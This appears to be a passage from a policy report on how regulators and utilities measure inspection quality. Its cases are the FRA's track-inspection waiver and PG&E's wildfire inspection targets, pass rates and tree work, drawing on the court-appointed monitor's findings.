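In April 2025 the US railroads' trade association, the Association of American Railroads, sought permission to cut visual track inspections from twice a week to twice a month and add a monthly automated inspection by vehicles that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver in December, but allowed a reduction only to once a week. The agency's evidence came mainly from trials that began in 2018, which indicated that automated measurement could improve safety. However, several railroads in those trials never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show that fewer visual inspections were safe. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, opposed the waiver. Unions argued that the technology cannot identify some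 defects and that experienced inspectors are especially valuable at switches. This objection is reasonable, because a vehicle that measures the position of the rails may miss a cracked or worn part that is still in the right place. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, also objected to the railroads' plan to allow up to 72 hours to deal with defects. The regulator instead required railroads to protect trains from the most serious defects immediately and from the others within 24 hours.

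### Performance rules and prescribed methods

Regulators can prescribe an inspection method, such as examining a beam at arm's length every two years. They can instead set a performance rule, which requires a result, such as finding 90% of cracks above a certain size, and lets the owner choose the method.

The main argument for performance rules is that prescribed methods can keep out better ones. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration slow-plays decision on expanding automated railroad inspection technology* (2025) reports the industry's complaint that track inspection still follows rules from 1971. Railroads can freely add automated inspections but need a waiver to cut visual ones, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. Without a waiver, new technology adds to a railroad's costs even if it finds more defects,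 which gives companies less reason to buy it.

An owner can follow a prescribed method and still miss the defect, as Arkansas did at the Hernando de Soto Bridge. The four analysts who downgraded the Edson crack all held their industry's highest certification. A rule requiring measurement of how well inspections detect defects might have revealed such weaknesses before a failure.

The argument for prescribed methods is that regulators can enforce them. An auditor can use records to check the date of an inspection and the inspector's qualifications, but cannot count defects that nobody has found. Prescribed inspections can also guard against weaknesses in a new technology that its supplier has not discovered. In a 2025 letter, a group of senators supported automated track inspection but warned against becoming "overly reliant" on it (U.S. Senate, 2025).

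Serious failures are too rare for regulators to judge an owner's inspections by them. Suppose a pipeline company averages one rupture every ten years with a good inspection program and two with a worse one. Its chance of going ten years without a rupture would be 37% with the good program and 14% with the worse one. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that the inspections work.

Risk targets have a similar problem. Guidelines in the Canadian pipeline standard set the highest tolerable risk of death for an individual at one in 10,000 per year. Companies estimate this risk with models that must rely on assumptions about how many cracks inspections miss and how large those cracks are. A company can therefore calculate an acceptable risk even when its data omit a dangerous crack like the one at Edson.

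A badly chosen performance measure can even reward misses. Under the railway waiver, a railroad must return to twice-weekly visual inspections if the automated system finds more than 2 defects per 100 miles. Suppose two railroads each have 5 real defects per 100 miles:

| | Share of defects found | Defects found per 100 miles | Keeps the reduced schedule? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Railroad A | 90% | 4.5 | No |
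| Railroad B | 30% | 1.5 | Yes |

Railroad B misses far more defects, yet it is the one allowed to inspect less. The Federal Railroad Administration has some protection against this. The measuring equipment must meet a federal standard, and the regulator can run its own vehicles over the same track and compare results. It also forbids railroads from lowering speed limits just before a measurement run and restoring them afterward without repairs, which would artificially reduce the defect count. The limit helps keep track in good condition, but meeting it does not show that the automated system finds enough defects to replace an inspector.

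A rule that set a maximum miss rate would have to define the defect's type and size, the inspection conditions and the number of false calls allowed. Otherwise, a supplier could pass by testing only large cracks or by marking everything as a defect. The owner or supplier would also need many known defects for the test. To support a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence for five types of defect at three sizes each, a system would have to find all 29 test defects in each of the 15 combinations, or 435 in total. If the supplier then changed the software, it might have to repeat much of the test with new specimens.

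Testing a tool on known flaws is more realistic for some assets than others. Pipeline suppliers can cut or grow flaws in test pipes, then use the same tool on thousands of kilometers of similar steel. Bridges vary much more, so a regulator might begin with one common and dangerous detail, such as a fatigue crack at the end of a welded plate. It could still require inspectors to get within arm's length everywhere else, as FHWA kept divers for work that sonar had not been shown to do.

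Regulators would also have to decide whether to hold people to the same standard. None of the 30 inspectors in the Purdue trial would have met a requirement to find 90% of the cracks, since the best found 60 of 70. If the rule applied only to machines, it could exclude a drone that found 80% of the cracks and leave the work to inspectors who found 65% on average.

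## Inspection targets, pass rates and what they count

Because few regulators limit how many defects inspections can miss, companies plan inspections around things they can count. Four of PG&E's targets for 2025, for example, don't depend on how many defects are found. Its wildfire plan called for 244,000 distribution and 48,788 transmission inspections. According to Filsinger Energy Partners, a separate quality-control group had to review 170,000 distribution and 17,450 transmission inspections.

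A company can meet its inspection targets and still leave dangerous defects in place. It can choose assets that are easy to inspect, rush each inspection, or check the work with a test that almost any inspection would pass.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Structures photographed | Wire between the structures and parts hidden from the camera |
| Miles patrolled | How many hazards each mile had and how many the patrol missed |
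| Images or records reviewed | How long and how carefully the reviewer looked |
| Repair tags closed | Whether a crew made the repair |

Contracts can use these units to set pay for the people doing the work. PG&E's *Vegetation Management Work Quality and Verification Enhancements* (2020), a set of slides, lists unit-cost pricing for tree removal and for the company's enhanced tree program. A contractor paid by the mile earns money fastest where there are few trees, while one paid for each tree removed has a reason to cut down healthy ones. A manager's bonus has a similar effect if it depends on the number of inspections completed.

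Paying for each defect reported would encourage false calls, and PG&E already cancels about one in seven of the tags it reviews. Pipeline owners can set terms for detection more easily, because suppliers state what their tools can find. TC Energy, for example, has a 90% requirement for crack tools, but digging at reported features cannot show whether a tool meets it. An owner could hold back part of the fee until the tool had also run through pipe with cracks whose locations only the owner knew.

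### Miles with few trees

Some of the best evidence on easy targets comes from PG&E's tree inspections. People did those inspections, so the problem of easy targets is older than AI inspection.

After a jury convicted PG&E of felonies related to a fatal 2010 gas explosion, a federal court appointed a monitor for the company's probation. The monitor, former judge Mark Filip, began checking tree work near power lines in 2019. In PG&E's enhanced tree program, contractors were supposed to identify trees that could hit a line and trim or remove them.

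Courthouse News' *Federal Monitor Finds Serious Flaws in PG&E's Wildfire Prevention Work* reports that Filip's team checked 71 miles of line and found 3,280 potential risk trees that the contractors had apparently missed. Most belonged to species that PG&E considered especially likely to start a fire if they touched a line, so many may have been healthy. But KQED's *PG&E 'Falling Short' in Removing Hazardous Trees Near Power Lines* describes three cases of trees touching live wires or within a foot of them. In one case, a contractor had falsely certified that the work was complete.

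In October 2020, Filip reported on how PG&E had pursued its 2019 target of 2,455 miles. According to Courthouse News, 92% of the miles counted toward the target through November 2019 had needed no tree work. Some stretches had no trees around them. The Los Angeles Times article *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* quotes Filip as saying the findings "strongly suggest" that PG&E put its targets ahead of reducing risk.

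An inspector may have to visit a mile to learn that it needs no work, so the 92% figure is not proof of a bad choice. The company's own risk rankings are stronger evidence. Filip's final report, published with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), gives the share of enhanced tree work that PG&E did in the riskiest tenth of its miles:

| Year | Share of work in the riskiest tenth |
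|---|---:|
| 2019 | 18.6% |
| 2020 | 6.3% |
| 2021, to the time of the report | Over 80% |

Choosing miles at random would have put about 10% of the work there, so PG&E did worse than chance in 2020.

PG&E denied deliberately choosing low-risk miles. In Courthouse News' *PG&E Denies Prioritizing Cleanup in Low Fire-Risk Areas*, the company says it also had to consider permits, weather and the availability of workers. It agreed to give more weight to the riskiest areas. Whatever the company intended, the target is flawed because it gives equal credit for a treeless mile and a dangerous one.

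The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) found that less than 5% of the enhanced tree work PG&E did in 2020 was on its 20 riskiest lines. The commission placed the company under enhanced oversight (CPUC, 2021) and later determined that it had completed the required corrections (CPUC, 2022).

Tower inspections had the same problem. By August 31, 2020, PG&E had climbed none of the 967 towers in high-threat areas that it had planned to inspect by then, but it had climbed 1,000 towers elsewhere. A single total would not have shown that the high-threat towers were missed. The company blamed a lack of specific guidance to the team.

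Weighting the work by risk helps only if the ranking is stable. The CPUC's Wildfire Safety Division, in *Audit Report on PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program* (2021), found that PG&E had supplied three conflicting rankings. One line, Woodacre 1101, was the second riskiest in one ranking and 184th in another. A company could improve its score by switching rankings, so it should commit to one before the work starts.

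### Misses per mile and misses per tree

The choice of unit can also change whether quality appears to be improving. These figures come from the enhanced tree work that Filip's team checked:

| Period | Trees per mile | Problems missed per mile | Trees without a missed problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall 2019 | 78 | 1.1 | 98.6% |
| 2020 | 268 | 3.5 | 98.7% |
| 2021 | 162 | 0.8 | 99.5% |

Missed problems per mile tripled in 2020, and Filip warned at the time that the work might be getting worse. PG&E disagreed, and the per-tree figures support its view. The miles checked in 2020 had more than three times as many trees, and the share of trees with a missed problem barely changed.

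But the per-tree figures make the work look better than it was, because most trees need no work. By the count PG&E gave the court, contractors looked at more than a million trees in 2019 and cut back or took down just over 180,000 of them. If the contractors missed problems on 1.4% of a million trees, as the fall results suggest, that would be 14,000 trees:

14,000 ÷ (180,000 + 14,000) ≈ 7%

In this example, contractors missed about 7% of the trees that needed work, five times the rate for all trees. Filip's team estimated that PG&E missed about 60,000 trees across its high-fire-threat territory in 2021, after both routine and enhanced work.

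### Twelve minutes per review

PG&E's quality-control reviewers each complete about 40 desktop reviews a day, which allows about 12 minutes per review in an eight-hour day. In that time, the reviewer has to examine the photographs, fill in a separate checklist and report any findings. If a review had 12 photographs, that would leave less than a minute for each.

This pace may be adequate for a simple pole but too fast for a complicated one. PG&E could test this by having reviewers examine photographs of known defects at different speeds. The annual target does not seem to require such a fast pace. If each of the group's roughly 35 contractors worked 250 full days a year, they could spend about 22 minutes on each of the 187,450 reviews, though training, leave and other duties would take some of that time.

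Counting the defects that reviewers find would not necessarily discourage rushing. Suppose 5% of structures have a serious defect, and a reviewer who works faster finds a smaller share of them:

| | Slower reviewer | Faster reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes per structure | 12 | 8 |
| Structures reviewed per day | 40 | 60 |
| Share of defects found | 80% | 60% |
| Defects found per day | 1.6 | 1.8 |
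| Defects missed per day | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Across a fixed total of 170,000 structures, reviewers would find 6,800 defects at the slower pace and 5,100 at the faster pace. But the faster reviewer reviews more structures and finds more defects per day, so a manager who sees only those two daily figures would prefer that reviewer. The number of reviews is even less informative for software, which can process any number of images without finding a defect.

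Inspection counts can also include work that nobody did. In May 2019 a contractor recorded an enhanced tree patrol as complete in an area burned by the 2018 Carr Fire. PG&E later told the court that the patrol never took place.

### A pass rate that is hard to fail

Through July 31, 2025, PG&E reported quality-control pass rates of 99.99% for distribution inspections and 99.90% for transmission inspections, against a target of 95% for both. These rates cover only critical tags (A, X and B), so an inspection can pass even if the inspector missed a condition that called for an E tag.

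Critical conditions are so rare that almost any inspector would meet the 95% target. In 2025, PG&E's aerial inspections in high-fire-threat districts produced 6,115 critical tags, or about 2.3 per 100 distribution structures. Suppose an inspection passes unless the reviewer finds a critical condition that the inspector missed. An inspector who reported nothing would then pass about 97.7% of the time, even if the reviewers caught every critical condition. If the true number of critical conditions were twice the number tagged, that inspector would still pass more than 95% of the time.

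PG&E's actual results were well above 97.7%, so its inspectors were reporting critical conditions. Taken literally, a 99.99% pass rate would mean they found more than 99% of these conditions. Urgent damage on a power line may be much easier to see than the cracks in the Purdue trial, where inspectors found 65%. But PG&E's reviewers probably miss some of the conditions that its inspectors miss.

Filip's team checked PG&E's work against broader criteria and got very different results. In 2021 it visited 1,628 distribution structures and found conditions that inspectors had missed on 27% of them. It also reviewed PG&E's aerial photographs of 304 transmission structures and found possible problems on 47% of the steel structures and 53% of the wooden ones. Few of the problems were emergencies, and the transmission figures include record-keeping errors and photographs too poor to judge. PG&E has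 since changed its instructions and training, so these are not estimates of its current miss rate, but they show that a pass rate for critical tags can leave out most of what inspectors miss.

### What a second look at the photographs can't find

A reviewer of stored images cannot find a defect that the drone did not photograph. If the worn side of a wire faces away from the camera, the inspector and the reviewer both see a sound wire, so the reviewer agrees with the inspector and the inspection passes. Reviewers at PG&E can request a new inspection if photographs are missing, but they may have no reason to if every required photograph is there.

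Filsinger Energy Partners visited poles and found four types of problem that PG&E's aerial photographs had not shown: exposed ground wires near the base, incorrectly grounded brace wires, worn wires leading to customers' buildings, and climbing steps too close to the ground. Having more people review the same photographs would not have solved this. PG&E has discussed requiring drone crews to take an additional photograph.

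Reviewers can also miss a problem because the inspection instructions leave it out. PG&E's standard requires vibration dampers on transmission spans longer than 200 feet, to protect the wire from fatigue. In August 2024, fatigue probably caused a fire on a 374-foot span without dampers. Filsinger Energy Partners later learned that inspectors were required to check the condition of existing dampers but not to look for missing ones. An inspector could therefore follow the instructions and pass the review without reporting that a span had no dampers.

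A separate quality-assurance group at PG&E checks about 2,000 inspections a year, mostly from the ground. By the end of July 2025, it had found only two discrepancies in distribution inspections. This is better evidence that the original inspections were good, because the group's inspectors can see things the photographs leave out. But the sample is small. At 2.3 critical tags per 100 structures, the 1,500 distribution checks the group aims to do each year would include only about 35 critical conditions.

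A test of inspectors' skill also needs a real chance of failure. After Filip's 2019 findings, PG&E introduced a competency test for tree inspectors and removed anyone who failed it three times, according to Courthouse News. Allowing three attempts makes the test easier to pass, since an inspector with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once.

### Defects found before equipment fails

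PG&E's newer indicator is the share of urgent defects that inspectors find before equipment fails. It rewards extra tags, and for distribution lines it counts only A and X tags as urgent, so inspectors can lower the score by finding defects before they become urgent.

Suppose inspectors find 90 urgent defects in a year and another 30 parts fail, so the score is 75% found in time. The next year, better inspections catch many defects early enough for a B tag, which allows more time for repair. Inspectors find only 30 defects that are already urgent, and 20 parts fail. The score drops to 60%, even though a third fewer parts failed.

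A related indicator adds the urgent findings and failures together to track the equipment's overall condition. It exceeded its limit shortly after PG&E approved it in December 2024 and was still above the limit in the monitor's May 2026 report. PG&E attributes this to its move from ground to aerial inspection, which gave inspectors new views of the equipment, and to its new X tags, which inspectors issued more often than expected.

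This explanation is plausible. If drones raise the number of urgent findings from 60 to 90 while failures fall from 40 to 30, the total rises from 100 to 120, and the indicator gets worse even though fewer parts fail. But the total would also rise if the equipment were deteriorating, so it cannot show whether PG&E is right. The company is considering a new limit, but reporting failures separately would be more useful because finding more defects does not increase the number of failures.

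Owners should also separate missed defects from late repairs. Between 2022 and September 2025, PG&E recorded 600 equipment failures on structures that already had an open B tag. Some may have involved a different part from the one tagged, but in others the inspectors had probably found the defect and the repair came too late.

### Why inspections still need counts

An inspection program misses every defect on the structures it doesn't cover. If defects are spread evenly, a program that covers 95% of structures and finds 80% of the defects on them finds 76% of all defects. A program that covers 60% of structures and finds 90% of the defects on them finds 54%.

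Counts are also easier to audit than detection rates, but a coverage figure is accurate only if the list of structures is complete. In 2021, a count showed that PG&E had missed its deadline for 5,107 distribution structures. The company had added 41,000 structures to its plan that July, largely because its earlier records were incomplete.

High coverage can also reveal a lot of damage. In 2019 PG&E inspected all of its roughly 685,000 distribution poles in high-fire-threat districts, along with transmission structures and substations there. The inspections produced 673,968 repair tags. Without the targets, PG&E could have missed many of those problems.

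### Measures to report alongside coverage

| Count | Measure to report with it |
|---|---|
| Structures or miles inspected | Share of the estimated risk covered, using a ranking fixed in advance |
| Photographs taken | Share of dangerous parts shown clearly enough to reveal the defects that matter |
| Reviews completed | Share of planted defects that reviewers report, and minutes per review |
| Inspections that pass | Share of critical defects that the original inspector found, based on random checks in the field |
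| Defects found before failure | Failures per 1,000 structures, with those already on an open tag listed separately |

Weighting inspections by risk can greatly change the measured coverage. PG&E has about 11,500 distribution spans of at least 600 feet in areas of high fire risk, and it estimates that 957 of them account for half of the total fire risk from these spans. Inspecting only those 957 would cover 8% of the spans but 50% of the estimated risk. The company should still inspect some of the others in case its risk model is wrong.

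PG&E's *Systems Inspections Quality Control* (2023) already requires staff to report both overall and critical pass rates every quarter, so PG&E could publish both without designing a new system. This would show how often inspectors miss less urgent conditions, some of which become dangerous before anyone repairs them.

PG&E also planned a more demanding test for 2026, a double-blind trial in which it would inspect the same 20,000 poles from the ground and from the air. A third party would compare the A and B conditions each method found. At the rates PG&E found from the air in 2025, the poles would have about 300 such conditions, enough for a useful comparison. PG&E intends to use the results to decide whether aerial inspections can satisfy the state's requirement for detailed inspections. To learn what both methods miss, it would also have to test some of the poles for internal decay.
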